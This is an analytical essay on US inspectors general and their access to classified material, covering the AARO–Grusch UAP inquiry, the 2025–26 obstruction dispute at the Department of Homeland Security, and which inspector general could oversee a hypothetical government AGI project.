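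Even on his account, the finding would be preliminary. For an urgent concern, the IG decides only whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the information "appeared credible". The Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) applied this test to the complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. A complaint that passes goes to Congress, and the IG doesn't have to establish first that it is true.

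In September 2023 Thomas Monheim, then the Intelligence Community IG, told Representative Tim Burchett that his office "has not conducted any audit, inspection, evaluation, or review of alleged UAP programs" under the Director of National Intelligence that would let it answer his questions, according to The Hill's *GOP rep renews UFO ‘cover-up’ claim after Intel watchdog response*. Burchett called this a cover-up. Another possible explanation is that the office passed a complaint to Congress, as the law requires, and left the underlying claim for others to investigate.

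### An office with a right to listen

Congress gave the task to the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022. AARO is not an IG. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment of All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office* (2024), the Secretary of Defense appoints its director, who reports to the Deputy Secretary and to the second-ranking official at ODNI. AARO therefore reports to one of the officials who would have to explain a hidden program, because the Deputy Secretary also chairs the Pentagon's senior committee for SAPs.

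Congress required AARO to write a history of the government's involvement with UAP since 1945, including "any program or activity that was protected by restricted access" and not clearly reported to Congress. The Government Accountability Office had to audit how AARO prepared the history. Twice a year, AARO must also tell the leaders of the armed services and intelligence committees about any UAP data that it did not receive because of classification "or for any other reason", though it can report only the cases it knows about.

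AARO's most unusual power is its right to hear from people bound by secrecy agreements. The rules are in section 3373b, printed with the U.S. Code's *Support for and oversight of Unidentified Aerial Phenomena Task Force*, and work as follows:

1. Someone with information about a UAP program, including a contractor's program, reports it through AARO's secure channel. The report "shall not be subject to a nondisclosure agreement" and does not break the laws on classified information.
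2. The cleared staff who run the channel share the report with AARO's analysts "regardless of the classification of information contained in the disclosure or any nondisclosure agreements". They may hold it back if it probably concerns a program that Congress already knows about.
3. If the report relates to a "special access program, or a compartmented access program" that nobody has "explicitly and clearly reported" to the defense or intelligence committees, the Secretary of Defense must notify those committees and congressional leaders within 72 hours of that determination.

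Officials may not punish anyone for such a report, for example by revoking a clearance.

AARO's access through witnesses is better than an IG's access in one respect, because a witness can describe a compartment to AARO without waiting for its owner to read anyone in. But a description does not let AARO inspect the program, and the statute gives AARO no subpoena power and no general right to "all records". In the 2024 edition, the statute's clause on data covered only intelligence agencies, but Congress rewrote that clause in December 2025.

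### The interview that never took place

From June 2023, AARO's staff tried repeatedly to arrange an interview with Grusch. AARO's *All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Invitations to Interview Mr. David Grusch* (2024) contains the correspondence. The director of the Pentagon's SAP Central Office had signed a memo authorizing people to give AARO UAP information despite their secrecy agreements, and AARO later obtained a similar memo from ODNI's office for controlled access programs.

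Grusch agreed to meet AARO on 14 November 2023 but did not come. He wanted written answers to several questions first. He was concerned that a UAP activity might share its security rules with an ordinary weapons program, so describing one could expose the other. He also asked whether the permissions covered waived programs, CIA projects not reported to ODNI's central office, and programs of the Energy Department and the National Security Council. AARO replied that the law was clear and that it could discuss his questions when he came in. By January 2024 it had concluded that he did not intend to share what he knew. In a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Whistleblower David Grusch refused to meet with Pentagon UFO office*, Grusch said that the two memos left his questions about the CIA and the National Security Council unanswered.

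AARO has the better reading of the statute, which protects "any information" that a person reports through the channel. But a witness who was wrong about this protection could lose their career or face prosecution, and AARO could have obtained written answers from the agencies concerned with little effort.

AARO also tried to get Grusch's testimony from the IGs. Its director, Sean Kirkpatrick, wrote that the Defense Department's IG had asked the Intelligence Community IG for the classified transcript on his behalf, but had been refused. He also wrote that Grusch had given the Defense Department's IG "NOTHING", which contradicts the 2022 complaint. A congressional staff member, apparently from the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained that the committee's staff could not question Grusch once he had entered the IG process, and had no access to waived programs anyway.

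The Intelligence Community IG had not reviewed the programs Grusch described, and AARO, which had orders to investigate, did not have the testimony he had given the IG. IGs have good reason to keep witnesses' statements confidential, since people would otherwise stop talking to them. But with Grusch's consent, the IG could perhaps have given AARO just the names of the programs, which AARO needed most.

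### AARO's historical report

AARO delivered the first volume of its historical report to Congress and published an unclassified version in March 2024. According to AARO (2024), its staff reviewed every official UAP investigation since 1945, searched classified and unclassified archives, and conducted about 30 interviews. They worked with the officials who oversee special access and controlled access programs to check the programs that interviewees named. AARO reported that every organization gave it full access.

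AARO found no evidence that the government or any company had recovered or reverse-engineered extraterrestrial technology. It concluded that some of the named programs did not exist, others were real secret programs with an ordinary purpose, and one was private. The aerospace companies that interviewees had accused denied any involvement. A supposed piece of an alien craft was an ordinary metal alloy. AARO attributed the claims largely to a small group of people repeating what they had heard from one another.

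Several interviewees described KONA BLUE as a secret Department of Homeland Security compartment for "non-human biologics". AARO's *UAP Records/Information Papers* explains that KONA BLUE was only a proposed SAP, which the department's leaders never approved. AARO traced the rumor to the paperwork for that proposal, even though the program had never started. The case also shows that sincere witnesses can be wrong about a program they were never part of.

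A writer for The Debrief argued that Congress had ordered a history of UAP but received a history of flawed investigations. Guthrie (2025), in a law journal article, raised the possibility that AARO lacks the access it needs. MeriTalk's *Is the Federal government doing enough to investigate UFOs?* reported that Representative Eric Burlison sought a select subcommittee to question Pentagon spending that he believed was paying for secret recovery programs.

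The Defense Department's OIG has not settled the question either. On 3 May 2021, it announced an evaluation of the department's actions on UAP, according to The Black Vault's *Did the DOD/OIG Get Correspondence From Congress That Initiated Their “Evaluation” on UAPs?* In an unclassified summary released in January 2024, the OIG criticized the department for having no comprehensive, coordinated approach to UAP, so the department could not be sure it would detect threats to flight safety and national security. This finding concerns how the military handles sightings and neither supports nor weakens Grusch's claim.

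### How much a negative finding proves

AARO could check the programs that its witnesses named and those in the central offices' records, and it probably did this well. But Grusch alleges that a program was hidden from the officials who are supposed to know about it, and asking those officials is a poor test of that claim.

How much an IG learns from finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden program if one existed. Suppose an IG thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a department is running a program it never reported. If the IG's search would find such a program nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the search would find it only two times out of ten, the chance is still about 8 percent.

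This doesn't make Grusch's claim more likely. Anyone can defend a claim about a hidden program by saying that it is hidden better than the last searchers assumed. Someone who considers recovered alien craft extremely improbable can reasonably dismiss the claim without a perfect search. The gap matters more for ordinary programs. While the White House was keeping the NSA's IG out of Stellar Wind, the IG's office could have searched every list available to it and truthfully reported finding nothing.

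### Testing whether the list is complete

The obvious remedy is a complete central register that the IG can search without asking the program's owner. The Pentagon's SAP database could form part of it, but Grusch's questions to AARO suggest there could be many other owners. He believed that some CIA projects never reached ODNI's central office. An IG would need every owner's list and written confirmation from each agency head that nothing is missing. An official could still lie, but signing a false statement would be riskier than leaving out a program when nobody has to explain the omission.

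Congress has taken small steps in this direction. DefenseScoop's *Congress wants to know more about the military’s UAP intercepts* (2025) describes three UAP provisions in the annual defense act, which became law that December. One gave AARO 180 days to account for the security classification guides that apply to UAP investigations. These guides tell staff what to classify, so finding a new one can lead an inspector to a program they didn't know about. Another provision requires briefings on UAP intercepts over North America since 2004.

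The three provisions did not include the UAP Disclosure Act that Burlison (2025) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. In July 2026 he offered a new version, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), that would create a public collection of UAP records with a central directory and a review board.

A register depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, so an inspector should also check the spending. In a budget reconciliation, auditors compare the total that Congress gave a department for secret work with the combined budgets of the programs on the register. Any money left over needs an explanation. But the Defense Department has failed every full financial audit since its first in 2018, so unexplained amounts are common there, and they are usually innocent.

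A program might also have no budget line. Contractors do some research on their own initiative and recover the cost through the overhead they charge on government contracts. In 2023 Congress barred them from recovering the cost of UAP research this way unless they make the information available to congressional leaders and the relevant committees. In 2026 Congressman Burlison's office asked MITRE, a nonprofit contractor that runs research centers for the government, for its UAP records, a log of anything it withheld, and the name of the federal official who could authorize its release. A congressman acting alone can't compel a reply, but an IG could subpoena a contractor for the same information.

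Section 3373b requires agencies and contractors to search for secrecy agreements relating to UAP and give AARO copies. This could help reveal even a program with no entry in the register, because its staff probably had to sign an agreement. But the provision relies on the people who hold the agreements to hand them over.

Protected disclosures don't have that weakness, and an inspector can use them to test the register. If insiders named 20 programs at random and the register already contained all 20, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that it covered at least 86 percent of programs. Real disclosures aren't random, and programs with very few staff are the least likely to produce a witness. An inspector therefore needs both documents and witnesses, and witnesses need to be sure before they speak that the inspector is allowed to hear what they disclose.

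## Homeland Security, 2025 to 2026: a refused read-in and a list of thirteen people

On 2 March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office for several months. Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, published the letter, in which Cuffari listed 11 refusals (Peters 2026). Nobody doubted that the secret material in dispute existed, and the 2016 Act had given IGs a much stronger claim to it than Horowitz had in his dispute with the FBI. In a separate dispute, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had allowed only 13 people to see a finding by Cuffari's office.

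### The read-in

After a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, the OIG opened a review of how the Secret Service, which is part of DHS, finds, receives and uses intelligence about threats to the people it protects. Some relevant information was in a compartment run by an intelligence agency outside DHS.

That agency approved Cuffari's request for access in 2025, which left only the read-in. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which links the department to the rest of the intelligence community, normally reads in DHS staff. From September 2025 it refused to read in Cuffari, and the review stalled. In November another outside agency approved some of his staff for a different compartment, which they needed for a criminal investigation. The DHS intelligence office refused to read them in as well.

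Cuffari called the read-in "purely ministerial", meaning that nobody at DHS had anything left to decide. If he described the procedure correctly, this seems right, because the agency that owns a secret is the natural judge of who needs to know it, and both owners had agreed to the read-in. Unlike the White House, which kept inspectors out of its own warrantless surveillance program, the DHS intelligence office was an intermediary blocking access to a secret it did not own. The office probably also had an interest in the outcome, since the OIG's reference number for the Secret Service review includes the office's initials, which suggests it was one of the subjects of the review it was holding up.

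The law is slightly less clear than Cuffari suggested. An IG's right of access covers material available to the IG's department, and both compartments belonged to other agencies, so DHS could argue that it had withheld none of its own records. Cuffari discussed the read-ins under a heading about information "outside of DHS", though he also included them in his list of denied DHS records. The argument is weak for intelligence that reached the Secret Service, since DHS then had it, but stronger for intelligence that never did. A review of a near-assassination may most need to examine the intelligence that never reached the Secret Service.

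### Eight databases

The other nine refusals on Cuffari's list concerned eight databases.

| Database | What it covers | What DHS did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement Integrated Database | Immigration enforcement | Revoked the OIG's access in November 2025, after about ten years |
| Integrated Security Management System | Employees and contractors eligible for classified information | Revoked investigators' standing access in September 2025 |
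| Counterintelligence Information Management System | Counterintelligence | Blocked access for a criminal investigation and for an audit |
| BorderStat | Border crossings and inspections | Refused direct access |
| TECS | Screening and admission of travelers | Refused access |
| Secure Flight | Screening of airline passengers | Supplied extracts but refused direct access |
| Unified Immigration Portal | Arrests, detentions and releases | Offered only predefined extracts |
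| Integrated Decision Support | Immigration and Customs Enforcement data | Refused access |

The department has a reasonable point about some of these. A right to "all records" doesn't obviously include a login, and an auditor who receives an extract has received records. Cuffari answers that auditors who see only an extract can't tell whether it is complete or accurate. That is persuasive when the audit depends on the data being right, but less so when the OIG wants to look for risks that might deserve a future audit. Still, the Act ties access to an IG's responsibilities and doesn't require an open case.

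Three of the 11 refusals affected the same criminal investigation. In early 2025 another law enforcement agency asked the OIG to join the case, which had national security implications. What followed was a series of obstacles:

- In April the OIG asked for access to the counterintelligence database. DHS proposed conditions that would have forced investigators to describe the case to people with no need to know, some of whom might have been connected to the suspects.
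- In July the department agreed to grant access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. The OIG obtained that authorization on 5 September, and the DHS intelligence office still refused.
- On 29 September DHS revoked the investigators' standing access to the database on security clearances, which had let them look people up without telling anyone whom they were looking at.
- In the autumn the intelligence office refused the read-in.

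None of this depends on the difference between a login and an extract. An extract would be of little use here, because the investigators would have to reveal a suspect's name to request one.

### The department's position

On 19 December 2025 Cuffari took the refusals to Noem, as the IG Act requires. Her general counsel, James Percival, replied on 30 January. Cuffari said that Percival would not grant access until the OIG gave further justification under a framework of "six distinct variables", and that this framework had no basis in the Act. Percival also raised the prospect of "fishing expeditions" and accused the OIG of wanting continuous, real-time access to every information system in the department.

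Cuffari denied asking for that. His own list shows he wanted standing access to one database and real-time analysis of another, so Percival seems to have exaggerated a real request.

On 4 March, Noem denied blocking Cuffari and said he could have anything in the department if he provided details about what he needed. She thus conceded that she was imposing a condition, and the Act contains no such condition. The OIG already tells the office concerned, in writing, the subject, scope and objective of every audit before it starts. In a criminal investigation, an IG has the most reason to keep details about what he or she needs confidential.

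Percival's letter also warned that telling Congress about the obstruction would be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Announces Investigation of Potential Obstruction of DHS Inspector General’s Oversight*. Peters called this a threat and told his staff to investigate. Percival apparently expected Congress to read the letter, since his assistant asked Cuffari to include it with any complaint. The warning therefore looks more like an attempt to discredit Cuffari in advance than to silence him. It still put serious pressure on him, because an IG has a duty to keep Congress informed and the department's top lawyer was accusing him of coming close to misleading it.

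Cuffari's own record is a reason to check his account. POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds* reports that in October 2024 the committee that examines misconduct claims against IGs found he had abused his authority with a $1.4 million retaliatory investigation of whistleblowers. But he gave a date for every entry on his list and a project number for most, and he offered the committees a full timeline. His complaints also predate Noem. Government Executive's *GOP lawmakers raise concerns over DHS report redactions, OIG cooperation* (2024) reports that two Republican lawmakers accused the department of "improper access restrictions" under President Joe Biden.

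### Thirteen people

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, runs the checkpoints at US airports. In July 2025 the department let passengers keep their shoes on during screening, ending a rule in force since 2006. Undercover auditors from the OIG then tried to take simulated weapons or explosives through the checkpoints. Several people familiar with the auditors' report told CBS News that it raised serious concerns about the change (*Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*).

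DHS raised the classification of a key finding to Top Secret and limited access to people Noem chose. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* quotes Cuffari's breakdown of the list: seven DHS employees, three members of Congress, two OIG employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission to read the finding, including TSA's leaders, who are responsible for the checkpoints where it identified problems.

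Noem had a good reason to restrict such a finding, because a description of what gets past screeners would help someone smuggle a weapon aboard. That reason justifies keeping nearly all of TSA's staff off the list, but hardly the person in charge of fixing the problem. The list's two places for the OIG are also odd, since more than two auditors presumably ran the tests and already knew the results.

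Noem's memo was dated 18 September 2025, and the OIG issued its final report on 1 November. DHS had 90 days, until 30 January, to tell the OIG whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them. Cuffari's office sent letters in December, February and March. In February he asked Noem to lift the restriction so that his staff could talk to TSA, which they hadn't been able to do in any substantive way since the memo. In late March, almost five months after the report, DHS still hadn't responded.

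Noem had testified that the department had carried out all of the report's recommendations. On 4 March Cuffari wrote to TSA that his office had received no evidence of this, written or oral. DHS and TSA called the warning misleading and said they had taken all the recommended steps, according to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. That could be true, because the officials on the list could have ordered changes without telling TSA why, but the OIG had no way to confirm it. DHS also pointed to more than 1,000 red-team tests that TSA had run on itself within a year, but these were not an outside audit.

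The list also disrupted the OIG's contact with Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley had arranged a classified briefing on the report in 2025 for members of both parties and both houses. According to Grassley in Rev's *DHS Oversight Hearings Day One*, Cuffari declined to attend, citing the memo. DHS lawyers briefed members of Congress instead, which a former official told CBS News was "completely inappropriate". The Government Accountability Office, which was reviewing the matter at Grassley's request, couldn't get the report or speak to the relevant TSA staff.

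Noem said in March that Cuffari didn't need her permission to brief members of Congress. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that only three members could hear about the key finding, which concerned airport checkpoints. Even the Pentagon's waived special access programs, the military's most closely held, are open to the leaders of every defense and intelligence committee. By this measure, Congress had less access to the finding than to those programs.

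### No veto and no notice

DHS used neither of its two lawful grounds for refusing its IG. Percival cited no statute limiting the IG's access. Cuffari wrote that no Homeland Security Secretary had ever sent him a written veto, and according to an article reproduced by Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (2026), no Secretary has ever used the veto power.

Noem could probably have lawfully vetoed the read-in request, because intelligence is one of the subjects the veto covers. But she would have had to give Cuffari written reasons, and he would have had to tell the President and Congress whether he agreed. Because the intelligence office declined to act, nobody had to sign anything. There is no public evidence that Noem ordered this, although she knew about it from Cuffari's December letter at the latest.

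Delay therefore had the same effect as a veto. Cuffari waited almost six months after the first read-in request before he wrote to the committees. He did so partly on his own initiative, because he thought the spending law requiring him to report such refusals had technically lapsed.

The department could still use the veto as a threat. In a letter to Noem, Duckworth wrote that Percival had reminded OIG staff, in at least one email, of Noem's power to halt their work. Noem then asked the OIG for a list of all its open matters, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider which to stop. A complete list would have included many inquiries unrelated to national security, which she had no power to veto. Duckworth called the request a fishing expedition, the same charge Percival had made against the OIG.

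The 13-person list is harder to judge under the Act. The OIG already had the finding, and two of its employees could read it, so DHS had not clearly denied it a record. Noem had not stopped the audit either, since the OIG completed it. The access clause and the veto both concern what an IG can find out, while the list limited whom Cuffari could tell. An IG must normally send a document that recommends a correction to the committees of jurisdiction, but the Secretary's memo made it nearly impossible to send them the most important part of this document. DHS also missed its 90-day deadline, apparently without consequences.

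### After Noem

Trump dismissed Noem on 5 March, three days after Cuffari's letter. She had faced questions about the letter at hearings that week, according to KIOS's *Trump fires Kristi Noem as DHS chief* (2026). The letter was probably not the main reason for her dismissal. The officials who spoke to CBS News for *Inside the decision to remove Kristi Noem as DHS secretary* emphasized the fatal shootings of two citizens during an immigration operation in Minneapolis and about $220 million of advertising.

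Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, appeared more willing to work with the OIG. The Washington Examiner's *What happens to Mullin's Senate seat if confirmed as DHS head* reported that he committed at his confirmation hearing to cooperating with the office's investigation of Corey Lewandowski, an adviser to Noem. On 25 March, the day after he took office, Welch and Blumenthal (2026) asked Cuffari how the department's lack of cooperation was affecting any inquiry into the advertising contracts. Lawyers for whistleblowers, writing in Just Security, put restoring the OIG's independence first on their list of reforms for Mullin. Mullin later encouraged staff to cooperate with the OIG, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Kristi Noem's Humiliation Sealed in Sweeping DHS Purge*.

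The new Secretary's encouragement does not by itself read anyone into a compartment. Cuffari had written that he would resume talks about access once the department's funding lapse ended. It ended on 30 April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026). Since then, there appears to have been no public confirmation that the intelligence office performed the read-ins, that DHS restored access to the databases, or that Mullin lifted the 13-person limit.

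The OIG was still publishing criticism of the department in August. It found that a policy from Noem's time had hindered an inquiry into disaster workers who skipped homes with Trump signs (Newhouse, 2026, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*).

Relations with Congress were still strained in November. In a letter to Mullin published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the department of repeatedly refusing the committee's oversight requests. He renewed all of them and set a deadline of 2 December. The letter doesn't mention the IG, so it provides no evidence on whether Cuffari got his access.

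### Fewer people to use the right

An IG who wins access needs staff to read the files, and IG offices have become smaller. The average IG office in a Cabinet department shrank by 19 percent between the end of 2024 and July 2026, according to a study by the Partnership for Public Service, a civil service nonprofit. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) describes the study and the fall in the number of reports.

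Many offices also lost their leaders. According to a statement in a U.S. Senate hearing record, Trump had dismissed 19 IGs. MeriTalk's *DoD, Labor IG Nominees Decline to Say They'd Hold Trump Accountable* gives about two dozen, including demotions. The administration withheld money from the IGs' joint council at the start of fiscal 2026, and several IG websites went offline. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, also describe canceled reports and deleted web pages.

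Not every IG sees decline. One acting IG called this "the best time" to be in the profession because of the government's focus on fraud, according to Newhouse's *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"* (2026). Both views can be right, because an office can do good work on fraud by contractors and benefit claimants, whose records it can subpoena, while doing less on its own agency's secrets. A drop in reports also doesn't show that agencies are refusing access more often, since smaller offices would publish less even if every official cooperated.

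Staff losses do more damage in compartmented work than in ordinary audits, because an office can't simply give the file to another auditor. Noem's list allowed two OIG employees. If one left, only one person in the office could discuss the airport finding until the Secretary approved a replacement in writing.

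## Who could refuse an inspector general in a government AGI project

As of December 2026, the US government has no publicly known classified project to build AGI. If it started one, the inspector general's position would depend heavily on which agency ran it. The Energy Department's IG would face a fairly narrow veto, the Defense Department's IG would face a very broad one, and a project run from the White House might have no IG at all.

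### What the government has instead

The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is a public program, led by the Energy Department, that applies AI to science, though its launch drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing and access to their models.

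On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An office with "Super Intelligence" in its name may therefore have nothing to do with AGI.

On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and created no new legal duties. The government does not appoint the auditors, who answer to a company's board and have no duty to inform Congress, so they are a poor substitute for an IG. However, an IG with jurisdiction over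 a company's government work could subpoena their reports.

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is a policy task force, not a laboratory. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The review was still under way in early December, when Wasinger and Yang (2026) advised the task force in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

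The armed forces buy AI from companies. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. The companies train these models themselves, so most of the training records are on company computers.

None of this rules out a secret project. A waived special access program would not appear in any public source, and the government could train a model in a company's data center without building its own.

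### Proposals for a national project

The best-known official proposal came in the November 2024 annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended giving those companies' supplies the Pentagon's top priority rating, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. The recommendation did not provide for an IG or any other watchdog.

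The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for oversight. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State that would make plutonium for the bomb. He dropped the matter when Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies. He trusted the government with AGI more than he trusted a private company, partly because American checks and balances had lasted for more than 200 years. He gave little detail about who would inspect the project. The warrantless surveillance program is a reason to want that detail, because the usual checks hardly operated inside it for its first few years.

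Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar were more worried about a central project. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argued that a few people who control advanced AI could use it to seize power. They recommended more oversight of leading AI projects, and more technical expertise in Congress and the executive branch to carry it out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. It predicts that rivals would notice the data centers and might sabotage them. If that is right, the government could not hide the project's existence for long, which would weaken one argument for keeping an IG out. The government would still have good reason to protect the technical secrets.

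### Five possible hosts

Under the U.S. Code, an IG's job covers the "programs and operations" of the IG's own agency, so jurisdiction depends on who runs the project, whatever its subject. The table compares five hosts, using the CIA as the example of an intelligence agency.

| Host | Inspector general | Who can veto, and on what grounds | How Congress learns of a veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
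| Energy Department | Energy IG | The Secretary, for Restricted Data, nuclear safeguards information, intelligence and counterintelligence | From the IG, within 37 days |
| Defense Department | Defense IG | The Secretary, for five kinds of information, including anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | From the IG within 30 days, then from the Secretary within another 30 |
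| CIA | CIA IG | The Director, to protect "vital national security interests" | From the Director, within 7 days |
| Executive Office of the President | None | Nobody needs one | No IG exists to report a refusal |
| Private laboratory under contract | The contracting agency's IG | The head of that agency, on the agency's usual grounds | By the agency's usual route |

On paper, the Department of Energy is the best of these hosts for an IG. The U.S. Code provision that lets its Secretary withhold listed kinds of information does not let the Secretary stop an audit. The last of the Defense Secretary's five grounds is a general category that could cover almost anything about a secret AGI project, and Energy's list has no equivalent.

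Unlike the Energy IG, the Defense IG can subpoena testimony. The U.S. Code exempts only federal employees from these subpoenas. Many of the engineers who know most about an AGI model would probably work for companies, so the Defense IG could subpoena them.

The National Security Agency, unlike the CIA, comes under the IG Act. The President appoints its IG. The Defense Intelligence Agency is also under the Act, but its director appoints the IG, who would therefore be a less independent check on a project the director wanted to protect.

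An agency can also refuse an IG without a veto by ignoring the request. But under a 2022 amendment to the IG Act, an IG who has reported a refusal to the agency head must notify Congress if the information is still missing 30 days later. This makes quiet delay harder at Energy or Defense, as long as the IG knows the information exists.

A project might also have several host agencies, as the Genesis Mission does. Each IG would then have a right to its own agency's share of the records but would need the other agencies' cooperation to get the rest. The 2016 Act lets the IGs' joint council mediate jurisdictional disputes, except on matters that intelligence IGs coordinate among themselves, and a dispute over an AGI project could easily fall under that exception.

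### Whether AI material could be Restricted Data

The Energy Secretary's veto would be much broader if model weights or training records counted as Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act limits that category to data about nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material. Such data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has classified it.

A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit this definition. Its weights come mostly from ordinary text and code, and its training logs are about computing. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can remove information from the category, but Congress defined the category, so the Secretary could not add AI by order.

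The case is harder if the project trains a model on warhead designs. Models can sometimes reproduce their training data, so a user might be able to recover the designs from the weights. Officials would probably treat those weights as Restricted Data, and it would be reckless not to. A model could also devise a new weapon design, which would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it.

Restricted Data is better read as covering weights from which someone could extract protected nuclear data, along with the parts of a log that reveal it. The Secretary might argue that it also covers any model able to help design a bomb, whatever its training. That reading is too broad, because a commercial model might have the same ability, and its owner would then be holding nuclear secrets on ordinary servers.

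Even under this narrower reading, a project could bring the whole set of weights within the Secretary's veto by adding a small amount of weapons data to its training set. The logs would be easier to separate. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* already requires the Energy Department to check documents on other subjects for Restricted Data (nuclear secrets) before declassifying them. Staff could use the same method to remove a few log entries and give the IG the rest.

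A Secretary who wants to refuse an IG may find the counterintelligence ground more useful. An AGI project would keep extensive records on foreign attempts to steal its weights and on employees who might help. Many of those records would be counterintelligence in the ordinary legal sense, and an IG would need them to judge whether the weights were safe from theft.

### The White House has no inspector general

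The IG Act applies to agencies that Congress lists, and neither of its two lists includes the Executive Office of the President. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* covers the Cabinet departments and some other agencies. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for Federal entities and designated Federal entities* covers smaller bodies, from Amtrak to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Congress also expressly excluded the Executive Office of the President from a third category, the other "Federal entities" that the U.S. Code requires to report each year on how they arrange their audits. An AGI project run by the National Security Council staff, which is part of the Executive Office, would therefore have no IG unless Congress created one.

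The White House has few computers and contracting officers of its own, so an AGI project run there would probably need another agency to pay for its data centers or lend it staff. That agency's IG could still examine the agency's part in the project. In February 2025, the Treasury's IG similarly began auditing the access that the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House body, had gained to the Treasury's payment systems. Such an audit can show what an agency gave the White House but might not show how the White House used it.

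The Government Accountability Office would also have difficulty getting access. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Congress strengthened the office's right to sue in 2017, but a lawsuit over a secret AGI project would still be slow and uncertain.

The Super Intelligence Force shows how unclear an IG's jurisdiction can be. Its leader, Clayton, also runs the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has an IG, but the force reports to the President and his chief of staff. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of two other agencies. If Clayton's office keeps the force's files, the Intelligence Community IG could reasonably claim access to them. White House lawyers could answer that the force isn't one of the Director's programs. The dispute matters little when the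 force is writing a policy report, but the same dispute would arise at a laboratory with the same structure.

### A laboratory's own records

The IG Act covers records "available to" the agency. This clearly includes anything a contractor has delivered and clearly excludes records the agency has no right to demand. It is less clear whether it includes records that the contractor still holds but would have to give the agency on request.

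The closest Supreme Court case is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), about the Freedom of Information Act. Private researchers had studied diabetes treatments with federal money, and the government had a right to their data but had never asked for them. The Court held that the data were not "agency records". A company could cite that decision against an IG, but an IG's right of access covers material "available to" the agency, not just "agency records". A file that an agency can get by asking is "available to" it in the ordinary sense, even if the file isn't yet an agency record. The IG probably has the better argument, though no court appears to have decided the point.

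A contract can prevent this dispute, and the Energy Department's contracts already do. Companies and universities run most of its national laboratories under contracts that make most records generated in the work government property and let the government inspect the rest. If the department built AGI at one of these laboratories, its IG could easily show that the training logs were available to the department.

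The Pentagon's AI agreements may give its IG much less. OpenAI's award in June 2025 was an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most procurement rules, including the usual audit clause. Even that clause mainly covers costs. An auditor could use it to check whether a company used the computing time it billed for, but it would be a weak basis for asking how a model behaved in training. The Defense Department's access instruction forbids contractors to deny records to its IG, and FAS's *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* highlighted that provision in an earlier version of the instruction. But an internal instruction binds a private company only to the extent that the company's contract or another law requires.

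If the contract doesn't give the IG access, the IG can issue a subpoena. The U.S. Code extends this power to data "in any medium" and to "any tangible thing", so it should cover training logs and probably a copy of the weights. But the IG can subpoena only material needed for work on the agency's programs, and a company could object that its earlier commercial research wasn't part of those programs. That would be a serious gap, because a government project would probably start from a model a company had already trained, and a fault in the finished system might date from that earlier training.

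### The same request at each host

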